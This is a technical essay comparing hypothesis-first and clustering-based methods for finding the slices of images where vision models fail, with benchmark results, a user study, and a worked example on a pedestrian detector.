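HiBug did worse with the cut-off raised to 0.8, naming the exact value in 64.2% of 352 problems, even though stronger correlations should be easier to find. The likely reason is that wrong tags weaken the correlation HiBug measures, so a true correlation of 0.85 can fall below the cut-off. An engineer who uses such a cut-off should set it well below the weakest correlation she wants to catch.

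### Overlap with the worst attribute slices

Gannamaneni and colleagues compared three data-first methods on the CelebA classifier that often took people in hats for artifacts. Two were Domino and Spotlight. The third, SVM-FD, fits a linear boundary between right and wrong predictions in CLIP's embedding space. Using the dataset's own labels for nine attributes, they found the five worst slices of one or two values. They then took the top slice from each method and divided the number of images it shared with each of the five by the number in at least one of the two:

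| Method | Images in top slice | Error rate | Overlap with the five worst slices | Share of all missed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13 to 0.24 | 64% |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31 to 0.32 | 33% |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11 to 0.16 | 24% |

They conclude that their own attribute slices are easier to act on. They also argue that Domino's slice is probably too general to be useful, because a single property is unlikely to explain 64% of a model's misses.

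The overlaps are low partly because the slices being compared differ in size. The largest of the five slices, people in hats who aren't bald, has 9,795 images. Even if all 4,050 images in Spotlight's top slice belonged to it, the overlap would be only 0.41. The actual overlap of 0.31 means that about 3,280 of them did. Spotlight had clearly found the hat problem, since people in hats make up about 81% of its top slice, compared with about 5% of the dataset.

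Spotlight doesn't describe its slices, so someone still had to notice the hats. Gannamaneni and colleagues looked at samples and found it hard to say what defined any of the three top slices. But they were looking for a combination of attributes, and an engineer could have learned most of what she needed from "hat" alone. SVM-FD did produce the description "a photo of a person wearing a hat". Domino's descriptions, such as "a photo of the vocalist person", were much less helpful.

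The bigger problem is that the benchmark's slices are built from nine listed attributes, so a method can score well only by finding those. People in hats who aren't bald account for about 4,300 of the classifier's 11,300 misses, which leaves around 60% unexplained. One of the most common wrong answers was "pompadour", a hairstyle, and none of the nine attributes describes hairstyles apart from baldness. A method that grouped all the pompadours into one slice would have found a real weakness but scored close to zero.

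Domino's fifth slice may be an example of this. It consists mostly of athletes, with descriptions such as "a photo of a tennis person", and sport isn't on the list either. The classifier missed 18% of them, about three times its average. Gannamaneni and colleagues accept that data-first methods could find more novel weaknesses than theirs, but say this helps only if someone can understand the slice.

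### Photos with a planted correlation

Most comparisons use photo collections in which a class usually appears with a particular background or attribute, and the known slices are the exceptions. *FACTS* (2023) describes a clustering method for this situation. It first trains a classifier to exaggerate its reliance on correlations in the data, so that the exceptions stand out as errors. It then clusters the images, sets aside those clusters the classifier labels accurately, and names the rest using frequent words from automatic captions. When most of the birds in a collection were on grass, it returned clusters including "bird in water" and "bird at sunset".

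Zhang and colleagues put GH-ESD's Precision@10 beside scores from earlier papers. (ViG-FACTS is a later version of FACTS, and the last column is for a correlation of 95%.)

| Method | Type | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Data-first | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | Data-first | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| ViG-FACTS | Data-first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| GH-ESD | Hypothesis-first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

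The best clustering method ties with GH-ESD on the first two datasets and comes close on the third. At 90% correlation in NICO++, ViG-FACTS is slightly ahead, at 0.67 against 0.66.

GH-ESD also had help on Waterbirds, because the task description given to its language model explained that the dataset's makers had cut birds out of photos and put them on different backgrounds. This description nearly reveals the answer, and the clustering methods received neither it nor the six settings named in the NICO++ prompt. An engineer who knows how her data was made can reasonably include that in the prompt, but the score then partly measures her knowledge.

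Konforti and colleagues ran both Domino and HiBug2 to compare them with their own method, so they had no obvious stake in which of the two did better. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used MetaShift, where cats are mostly indoors and dogs outdoors, and MNIST-Sum, where the model adds two handwritten digits. In MNIST-Sum, they coloured most examples of one pair of digits red and made another pair rare.

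They gave two scores. Precision@10 covers only the ten top-ranked images in the slice that best matches a known one. The other score is the share of *all* the images in that slice that belong to the known one. These are the results for an ordinary network:

| Dataset | Domino, top ten | HiBug2, top ten | Domino, whole slice | HiBug2, whole slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
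| CelebA | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| MetaShift | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

On the top ten images in each slice, Domino scores higher than HiBug2 on two datasets, about the same on one and lower on one. On whole slices, HiBug2 scores higher on three of the four. This is probably because Domino ranks images by how well they fit a cluster, so its first ten are the cleanest. HiBug2 doesn't rank images, since every image with the right tags fits equally well, and its scores on the top ten and on whole slices are almost the same.

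Which score matters depends on what the engineer will do with the slice. If she only wants to look at a few images for ideas, she will see the top ten. If she wants to compute an error rate or pick out images for retraining, she needs the whole slice, and on Waterbirds 95% of Domino's best-matching cluster didn't belong to the known slice. Not every clustering method loses precision like this. *FACTS* reports that its precision on Waterbirds stayed fairly stable down to the 642nd image.

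Domino's 0.53 on Waterbirds is about half the 1.00 in the previous table, probably because the validation images differ. In the official validation set, birds and backgrounds no longer go together, so there are plenty of exceptions to cluster. Konforti and colleagues instead drew their validation images from the training set, where exceptions are rare, because a user wouldn't normally have a set that reveals the slices. Domino's score also fell, though less, when Jiang and colleagues removed the exceptions altogether. Perfect scores on the official set are therefore a poor guide to how well a data-first method will do with few examples of the failure.

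Methods within one family can differ as much as the two families do. Spotlight scored only 0.05 on Waterbirds in the same test, even though it had the highest overlaps of the three methods in the hat experiment. Konforti and colleagues' own method scored between 0.78 and 1.00, but it works only with a network that first predicts labelled concepts, and for Waterbirds those concepts include the background.

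### Errors on single objects

The two approaches are harder to compare on object detection because one photo can contain many objects. Zhang and colleagues built GESD, the benchmark behind their comparison of sentences with tags, to address this problem. They ran four object detectors on about 12,000 public photos of everyday scenes, streets and faces, and pooled the errors. The three researchers drew their 21 patterns, such as closed umbrellas that the detectors missed, from these errors. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects fitted each pattern.

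The table gives the precision of the top five, ten and 20 results, with HiBug running on GPT-5.2:

| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

FACTS is the only data-first method here, and the test didn't suit it. It classifies whole images, so Zhang and colleagues marked a photo as wrong if the detector made a mistake on any object in it. If a detector misses one car out of 20, this label shows that the photo contains an error but not which car was missed. FACTS's score of 0.28 is evidence that this adaptation works badly, not that clustering does. A fairer comparison would include a method that clusters the embeddings of the objects themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe such a tool,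 VISLIX, but didn't test it.

GESD therefore mostly compares hypothesis-first methods with each other. With the same language model, GH-ESD and HiBug2 score almost the same on the top five results, but GH-ESD does better lower down the list. It scores higher both on objects that the detectors missed (0.79 against 0.72 for the top ten) and on things they reported wrongly (0.64 against 0.51).

GH-ESD scored higher than HiBug2, even though the scoring rule should favour HiBug2. The rule counts only the best match for each known slice, and HiBug2 reported 3,666 slices while GH-ESD reported 102, so HiBug2 had more chances of a lucky match. For example, if a known slice makes up a fifth of the data and a program draws lists of ten images at random, the best of 102 lists will usually contain at least five members of the slice, and the best of 3,666 will usually contain at least seven.

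The number of slices matters even more to the engineer who has to read them. 74% of GH-ESD's sentences and 36% of HiBug2's slices matched a known pattern, so an engineer who read them all would have to reject about 27 sentences from GH-ESD or about 2,350 slices from HiBug2.

The best-matching sentence can still describe an error poorly. For strollers that the detectors mistook for bicycles, GH-ESD's best sentence was "folding bicycle", and only two of its top ten results were correct.

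### What people make of a cluster

Eyuboglu and colleagues left user studies to future work, and Johnson and colleagues ran one with 15 people the following year. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photos and left it with whatever weaknesses it had, which is an advantage over most of the tests above, where the flaws were planted.

The study covered five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and used 20 groups of images each from Domino, PlaneSpot and a random draw of the network's errors. The participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, up to 20 images at a time, and wrote down where they thought the network was failing. Three participants described each group.

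A description counted as correct if the network recognised the object at least 20 percentage points less often on photos that fitted it. Johnson and colleagues found enough such photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images out of 20 that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

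Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. People who saw a random handful of errors still guessed a real weakness 35% of the time, so the clusters can't account for all of the 73%.

PlaneSpot's groups looked as uniform as Domino's but led to fewer correct descriptions. Of the cluster descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all cluster descriptions.

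A tidy-looking cluster can mislead people because of how these methods choose images. Suppose a network misses 30% of all giraffes, and also 30% of the 200 giraffes standing behind trees. A method that looks for errors may pick 20 of the 60 giraffes behind trees that the network missed. People who see only those 20 will wrongly conclude that the network has particular trouble with giraffes behind trees, because they don't see the 140 it recognised. A hypothesis-first method avoids this mistake by computing the error rate over all images with the tag, but wrong tags and testing too many slices can still make its results wrong.

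All three people gave the same description for only a quarter of the 40 clusters, such as "broccoli on pizza" for one of them. For 30% of the clusters, all three descriptions were different. A team that uses clusters should have several people describe each one separately and then test every description on new photos.

The study included no hypothesis-first method, so it doesn't show whether a list from a language model would have done better or worse than 73%. It was also small and used images of everyday objects. Clusters of X-rays might be easier or harder to describe, and radiologists would have to describe them.

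### What the benchmarks can't reward

Johnson and colleagues object that benchmarks with known slices keep testing for the same errors, the ones somebody has already labelled. I think this is the main reason to be careful with nearly all the scores above. The errors in these tests come from things like gender, hats, carriages and water in the background, which people and language models can easily name. None comes from something like a slight colour cast in one factory's cameras, which would be much harder to list, so the tests favour hypothesis-first methods.

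However, planted correlations are also easy for clustering to find, because they are strong, they affect many images, and their cause often fills half the picture. We can't infer from the scores of 1.00 on Waterbirds how well either approach would find a subtle weakness caused by a small part of the image.

GESD is more realistic because the researchers described patterns they had seen in real errors. GH-ESD matched about 19 of the 21 patterns, which suggests that much of what experts notice in a detector's mistakes can be foreseen, at least with the help of captions. But Zhang and colleagues substituted right answers outside the 21 patterns, which can hide real weaknesses. If the detectors often missed cars seen through a wet windscreen, and none of the three researchers had described this, the benchmark would contain no such errors. A clustering method couldn't find the pattern, and if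 a language model proposed it, the proposal would count as a false alarm.

Chen and colleagues write in HiBug2 that methods with such different workflows are hard to compare fairly, and they ask for a standard benchmark. Johnson and colleagues' procedure would be a good start. Each method could examine the same ordinary model and describe in words the ten slices where the model does worst. People who didn't know which method had produced which slice would then find new photos for each and measure the error rate. A method would get credit for any real weakness it found, even one that nobody had anticipated. With five methods and 40 photos for each slice, the test would need about 2,000 matching photos, and collecting them would be far less work than GESD's 1,500 hours.

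### Choosing for a project

For the pedestrian detector, a hypothesis-first method is the better place to start. The causes of its errors are likely to include light, clothing, distance and things that hide people, which language models know about and vision-language models can mostly recognise. The engineer also needs results in words, because she has to ask someone to film more of whatever the detector misses. If a regulator asks how the detector performs with umbrellas, this method lets her give an error rate with its uncertainty even if umbrellas turn out to be harmless, whereas clustering gives no information about conditions it doesn't flag.

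For a factory that inspects metal castings, I would instead start with Domino or a similar method, provided that there are enough errors to cluster. A language model may suggest little beyond scratches and shadows, and a vision-language model that has seen few castings will tag them badly. The inspectors know castings well and may recognise a cluster at once. If the validation set has only 30 errors, they could simply look at all of them.

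Clustering needs no attribute list and no audit of tags, so it suits a quick first look at a model that may soon change. Tagging is worth the work when a team will test many versions of a model on the same images, because the team can reuse the tags.

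## Causes that are not on the list, and how to look for them

The engineer's list for the pedestrian detector has 11 attributes. If she searches them and finds no error slice, she has some evidence against those 11 as causes, within the limits of her tags and sample size, but she has learned almost nothing about other possible causes. The main objection to hypothesis-first methods is that they can't find a cause that the language model left out.

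An omitted cause can still lead the search to flag a listed attribute that is correlated with it. Suppose the detector misses 30% of the pedestrians filmed through a wet windscreen and 5% of the rest, whatever they are carrying. If the windscreen was wet for 80% of the people with open umbrellas and 10% of everyone else, the detector misses 25% of the first group and 7.5% of the second. The search flags umbrellas, which don't cause the misses, but the engineer will then look at some rainy photos. If the omitted cause is unrelated to every listed attribute, it raises the error rates of all the slices about equally and none of them stands out.

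### Four ways to miss a cause

The simplest gap is an attribute that the language model never proposes. Chen and colleagues concede that this can happen on uncommon tasks, and HiBug's interface lets users add their own attributes. Showing the language model pairs of images, as HiBug2 does, also helps. But ordinary causes are sometimes missed too. Zhang and colleagues found no match for surfboards lying on land, one of the 21 known patterns in the part of their benchmark that covers segmentation (outlining each object). Most people could have guessed that a model might associate surfboards with water.

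Other causes are hard to put into words. A foundry inspector may recognise a bad surface at a glance but struggle to describe it, and a language model can only propose attributes that text can describe. The inspector can instead define the attribute by example, but only after noticing it. They pick 50 castings that have the look and 50 that don't, and a small classifier trained on embeddings of their images tags the rest.

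The tagging model may also fail to detect an attribute that is on the list. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) tested tagging by caption, where one model describes each image and a language model decides whether the description implies the attribute. With captions from LLaVA-NeXT, the F1 score was 0.61 for objects but only 0.40 for textures and 0.45 for emotions. With the older BLIP-2, the scores were 0.64, 0.38 and 0.24. The captions often used a general word, such as "pattern" for a dotted pattern. A direct question about dots would probably do better, and so would a current model. This gap is easy to overlook because the attribute still has a row in the results and looks harmless there, even though its tags are close to random. The audit of tags by hand catches this.

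Finally, the cause may lie outside the image, in the scanner, the hospital, the software that compressed the file or the team that labelled it. Captions and questions about the picture are unlikely to reveal these causes. However, the files often come with a record of the device, date, place and settings, which the engineer can add as columns to her table without tagging anything.

### Whether clustering avoids the problem

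A data-first method needs no list, but it can group images only by properties that its embedding represents. CLIP learned from captioned images, so it may poorly represent things that captions rarely mention. Choi and Lim acknowledge that their data-first method can find only what CLIP encodes.

Chen and colleagues make the related complaint that CLIP's embeddings mix attributes together. They plot faces that share seven tags (female, young, blonde, white, serious, no beard, no makeup) and find them scattered across the embedding space. The plot is weak evidence, because flattening hundreds of dimensions into two distorts distances, and women who share seven tags can differ in many other ways. But it illustrates how a weakness tied to one attribute might be split among several clusters.

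Spotlight uses the tested model's own embeddings. This helps because the model's last layer computes its answer from the embedding alone, so anything that changes the answer must also change the embedding. But different causes can change it in the same way. If fog and glare both make a pedestrian's embedding resemble that of background, both kinds of photo may fall in the same region, and a person looking at them may see no common theme.

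Clustering can also find a group of images that nobody can name. The engineer can still pick similar images from an unlabelled pool and train on them, but she can't explain in a safety report when the detector is likely to fail. Clustering can find some causes that a written list can't include, though it misses others.

### What captions add to the language model's guesses

Zhang and colleagues tested GH-ESD's two sources of hypotheses separately on their detection benchmark:

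| Source of hypotheses | Precision@10 |
|---|---|
| Language model's knowledge | 0.62 |
| Captions of the data | 0.21 |
| Both | 0.73 |

The patterns drawn from the language model's knowledge and those drawn from the captions overlapped by only 14%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sources complement each other, which seems right. Most of the patterns come from the language model's knowledge, but the captions lead to some that it misses.

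The rise from 0.62 to 0.73 does not measure how many unexpected causes the data reveal, because the vision-language model writes each caption with a focus on an attribute that the language model has proposed. Zhang and colleagues do this on purpose, because free captions vary too much to summarise. The captions can therefore add a value that the language model did not propose, such as a bicycle hidden by a pushchair, but they are less likely to add a new attribute.

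Pooling two sets of hypotheses is also unlikely to lower the score, because only the best match for each known pattern counts. A fairer comparison would test the pooled set against an equally large set drawn from the language model's knowledge alone.

The benchmark can't test whether the method finds unexpected errors either, since it contains only errors its makers had already described. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete. A better test would use failures a team discovered only after deploying its model. The language model would write its list from the original task description, and the score would be the share of those failures that the list covers.

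### Starting from the difference between right and wrong cases

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model some evidence about the errors before the model writes any hypotheses. LADDER works on one class at a time, such as chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung.

LADDER first fits a linear map from the tested model's embeddings to those of a vision-language model, so that it can compare them with sentences. Let g(x) be the mapped embedding of image x. The program then computes

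d = (average of g(x) over correct cases) − (average of g(x) over wrong cases)

This vector points towards whatever the correct cases have more of. The program then searches a large collection of sentences for the 100 or 200 whose embeddings t have the highest dot product d · t. For collapsed lungs, the sentences come from radiology reports, and several of the top ones mention chest drains, which the reports call chest tubes.

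GPT-4o reads these sentences, without seeing any images, and writes hypotheses about what the classifier relies on, with five test sentences for each. The prompt includes the task and image type but none of the suspected causes. To test a hypothesis H, the program averages the embeddings of its five sentences into t_H and gives every image the score g(x) · t_H. A low score suggests that the image lacks the attribute. The low-scoring images form an error slice if their error rate is at least ten percentage points above the error rate for the class.

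On the chest X-rays, the classifier recognised about 98% of the collapsed lungs that had tubes by this measure and 31% of those that didn't. On Waterbirds, where the known flaw is the background, LADDER also reported a weakness related to flight, which nobody had planted. The classifier was right on 97.3% of the waterbirds in flight and 68.6% of the others.

These gaps are probably too large, because the test partly repeats the search. By the definition of d, the average score of the correct cases exceeds that of the wrong cases by exactly d · t_H. The program picked sentences for which this product is high, and GPT-4o based its hypotheses on them. On the images that produced d, the correct cases therefore tend to score higher even if the sentences describe them badly. Separate labels for the tubes suggest a smaller gap. In the experiments on repair, Ghosh and colleagues report that the classifier's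 accuracy on collapsed lungs without tubes is 60.3%, about twice the 31%. The two figures may cover different images. Even so, an engineer who uses LADDER should tag its hypotheses with an independent model and test them on new data.

The repair results are better evidence that the hypotheses were useful. Ghosh and colleagues retrained the classifier's last layer once for each hypothesis, on data balanced for that attribute. They then classified each new image with the version whose hypothesis best matched the image. Accuracy on patients without tubes rose from 60.3% to 76.2%, while the best other repair method reached 71.3%.

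They also compared LADDER with Domino and FACTS on three sets of ordinary photos and three of medical images. LADDER had the highest Precision@10, with an improvement of 50% over the other two on the medical images. But Zhang and colleagues report that FACTS scored higher than LADDER on ordinary photos, with 1.00 against 0.86 on Waterbirds and 0.90 against 0.85 on CelebA. They took most of their figures from the original papers, so the tested models differ. FACTS also has the easier task, because it first exaggerates the classifier's flaw, whereas LADDER examines an ordinary classifier. LADDER's lead is therefore more convincing for medical images than for ordinary photos.

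### What the sentences have to contain

LADDER replaces the list of attributes with a collection of text, and it can only find causes described in the text. Ghosh and colleagues show the benefit with an artificial dataset of birds. In nearly all the training images of one class, a yellow box stands to the left of a red box, while in the other class the boxes stand anywhere. A tag for "yellow box" or "red box" wouldn't reveal the flaw, since every image has both. LADDER's first hypothesis was the relative position of the boxes. It could find this because the captions, written by GPT-4o, described where the boxes were. Captions that read only "a bird with two boxes" would have hidden the flaw.

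For mammograms, the collection is much closer to a list. Its sentences come from templates that the developers of an earlier model wrote with a radiologist for a fixed set of findings, such as masses, calcifications and skin thickening. A cause that the templates don't cover can't appear among the retrieved sentences.

When images have no captions or reports, a vision-language model can write descriptions of the correctly classified ones. Ghosh and colleagues found that generated descriptions worked about as well as real captions for ordinary photos, but real radiology reports worked better than generated ones for chest X-rays. They had no suitable model for describing mammograms. The need for real reports should shrink as generated ones improve, though a generated report will still omit whatever its model can't detect.

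Ghosh and colleagues also looked for causes outside the image. They used the records that came with a set of mammograms, which included the patient's age, the site, the machine and technical settings from the image file. They gave GPT-4o the records of the cancers that the classifier had detected, and it proposed attributes that might matter. The program then used the recorded values to compare accuracy between groups for each attribute. Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and younger ones, and by ten points between two values of a setting that determines whether low pixel values appear white or black.

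The second finding is a good example of a cause that a list based on the picture's contents would miss. But finding it hardly required a language model, because the records are already a table and the engineer can run the search and statistical tests from the earlier sections on every column. This also avoids a weakness of the prompt, which includes only correctly classified patients and so can't show whether a value is rarer among misclassified ones. If a setting appears to matter, she should check whether it merely identifies one hospital or machine, because changing the setting would then not fix the errors.

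### Changing the list after seeing results

A list can also grow as the results come in. AdaVision, a tool that Gao and colleagues presented in 2022, has a person guide the search. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the user and a language model first write captions of possible failures. The program matches images to each caption and picks the captions with high error rates. The user then adds detail to those captions and repeats the search. If "a person with luggage" had a slightly high error rate for the pedestrian detector, the user might next try "a person pulling a suitcase" and "a person behind a luggage trolley".

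Chen and colleagues object that having a person look at the images between rounds takes a lot of human effort and can't guarantee that the user will find every bug. The point about effort is fair, but HiBug can't guarantee finding every bug either. A person looking at the images may also notice something that wasn't in any caption, which a fixed list doesn't allow. The main risk is that picking the wording with the most errors for ten rounds can overstate the final caption's error rate, so that caption needs a test on new images.

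*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* gives the person's role to a language model. Its program, SAIA, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to investigate what raises or lowers a vision model's score for an object. The agent looks at the highest-scoring images, proposes explanations, and generates or edits images to test them. When the agent reaches a conclusion, a second copy of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for images that should score low. If the two sets' scores don't differ enough, the agent gets the results and starts another round.

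In one example, the agent first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears best in educational settings. In the new images, scores were high when a child was playing with the bear, so the agent revised its explanation. Most investigations ended after two to four rounds. The maximum of ten rounds cost about $3.

The evaluation used 130 artificial models, each built to depend on a known attribute. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute, and lowers the score if it is missing. For example, a bird detector might give full scores only to birds on beaches. SAIA's explanations predicted the scores of new generated images better with each round, and better than explanations from three alternatives, including the best of ten agents that didn't check their conclusions. This measure is nearly the same as the check SAIA uses to improve its explanations, so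 it favours SAIA. When GPT-4 judged which explanation was closer to the truth, it preferred SAIA's in about 60% of comparisons for models that depended strongly on their attribute, where 50% would be a tie.

SAIA did worse on models with unusual biases, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. The paper attributes this mainly to the language model's priors. More rounds of testing improved the results but didn't fully make up for a poor first guess. The image generator has similar biases. It almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. When its images were mostly of men, SAIA needed more rounds to find that a tie detector relied on the wearer being a man.

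It is also hard to find every cause when each one is enough on its own. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that needed two at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach. Where either attribute was enough, it found both in only one of five models, probably because it stopped after finding one. Real detectors can easily have several unrelated weaknesses, so an engineer should restart the agent after each finding and tell it to look for something else.

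SAIA concluded that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. On real photos, the average score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. Some of SAIA's other findings were much weaker on real photos. For example, CLIP's score for "teacher" was 0.25 in classrooms and 0.23 elsewhere. None of the engineer's 11 attributes for her pedestrian detector mentions crosswalks. She should add "on a crosswalk: yes, no" to her list and test it like any other attribute, because a lower score isn't necessarily an error, and people away from crosswalks may also be smaller or further away.

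### Learning the attributes from the images

ConceptScope builds its list from the images. Choi and Lim train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of entries from a large dictionary. Training penalises the network for reproducing the embedding inaccurately and for using many entries, so each entry tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as sand or a turtle's shell. GPT-4o names each entry from the images that activate it most, but the later steps don't use the names. An entry can therefore stand for something that no language model proposed, or that has no good name.

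The program then sorts the entries for each class by how much they contribute to CLIP's recognition of it. It measures this by covering the part of the image that activates an entry, and separately covering everything else. Entries that contribute a lot, such as a turtle's shell, count as part of the object, and the rest, such as sand, count as context. If a context entry is unusually strong in the images of a class, the program reports it as a bias. In ImageNet, about 75% of the photos of leatherback sea turtles show them on beaches and only 15% underwater. It also reported necklaces on mannequins and ice rinks in New York City.

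On NICO++ at 95% correlation, ConceptScope had a Precision@10 of 0.74, slightly above GH-ESD's 0.69, though these correlations too were planted.

ConceptScope examines the training data, so it can find a bias even if the test set has no images that expose it. But a bias in the data doesn't prove that a model makes errors because of it. To make that link, Choi and Lim split test images by how strongly they show the object and the usual context. Across 34 ImageNet models, accuracy was highest when both were strong and lowest when both were weak. The useful comparison is among images that show the object clearly, where accuracy was lower without the usual context. An engineer could do the same with her detector by treating each dictionary entry as an extra tag and running the usual tests.

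Another approach is to keep the written list but make it enormous. Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues (2025), in *CUBIC*, extract about 160,000 phrases from web captions and test each one on a classifier without using any images. Suppose the classifier decides whether a person is wearing glasses. The program embeds "person" and then "blonde hair, person", and takes the difference between the two embeddings. It then computes

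score = n · (difference) / (length of the difference)

where n is the direction, with length 1, in which the classifier moves from one answer to the other. A score far from zero means that adding the phrase pushes the classifier towards an answer. A language model removes phrases that ought to do so, such as "spectacles".

A list this long will omit far less than one with 40 attributes, and the method requires no examples of failure. But it works only for linear classifiers that use the embeddings of a model like CLIP, which rules out the pedestrian detector. It also doesn't measure an error rate, so Méndez and colleagues' top phrases are still hypotheses to test on images.

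### Looking at the errors that the tags don't explain

An engineer who has a table of tags can check for missing causes without a new method. The engineer can first fit a model that predicts, from the tags alone, whether the tested model gets each image wrong. A set of decision trees works well because it can pick up combinations of tags. The engineer should fit it on some drives and evaluate it on others.

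Suppose the detector misses 800 of 10,000 pedestrians: 350 of the 1,000 in dark clothing at night and 450 of the other 9,000. If the predictor finds this combination and little else, its AUC is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

An AUC as low as 0.68 doesn't prove that the list is incomplete. If dark clothing at night were the only thing that affected the detector and the remaining misses were random, a perfect set of tags would score no higher. To check, the engineer fits a second predictor that also takes an embedding of each cropped pedestrian as input. Its AUC on the held-out drives is 0.72, so the images contain some information about the misses that the tags lack. If the second predictor had done no better than the first, either the tags would be nearly sufficient or the embedding would lack the same information as the tags.

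Next, she takes the 450 misses for which the tags predict a low risk and keeps those where the detector was confidently wrong. For a missed pedestrian, this means a score near zero instead of one just under the cut-off. Near misses are more likely to be luck. She clusters the embeddings of the 130 that remain and looks at each group:

| Group | Confident misses | What she sees |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | People behind the glass of a bus shelter |
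| B | 24 | Nothing in common, but all from the same car |
| Left over | 68 | Nothing in common |

The groups contain only errors, so she still needs the miss rate for everyone behind glass. She adds "behind glass" to the list as a yes-or-no attribute and tags all the pedestrians. Outside the slice for dark clothing at night, the detector misses 60 of the 150 pedestrians behind glass (40%) and 390 of the other 8,850 (4.4%). She then collects 80 new photos of people behind glass. The detector misses 26 of them, or 32.5%, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 43%, so the weakness is real but somewhat smaller than it first looked.

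She checks the records for group B. That car filmed 400 of the 9,000 pedestrians, and the detector missed 44 of them, or 11%, compared with 4.7% for the other cars. Its camera has a slight green tint. No language model is likely to have suggested this, and the tint wasn't obvious in individual pictures, but the first search would have found the car's higher miss rate if the data had included a column for the car.

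The 68 remaining misses may be due to chance, or they may have causes too rare to form a group or that the embedding doesn't represent. She can repeat the clustering with the detector's own embeddings, and again when she has more data. She should also record the failures people report once the detector is in use, and check what share of them fall outside every slice she has found. If that share is large, the list needs more work, even if the search results look good.
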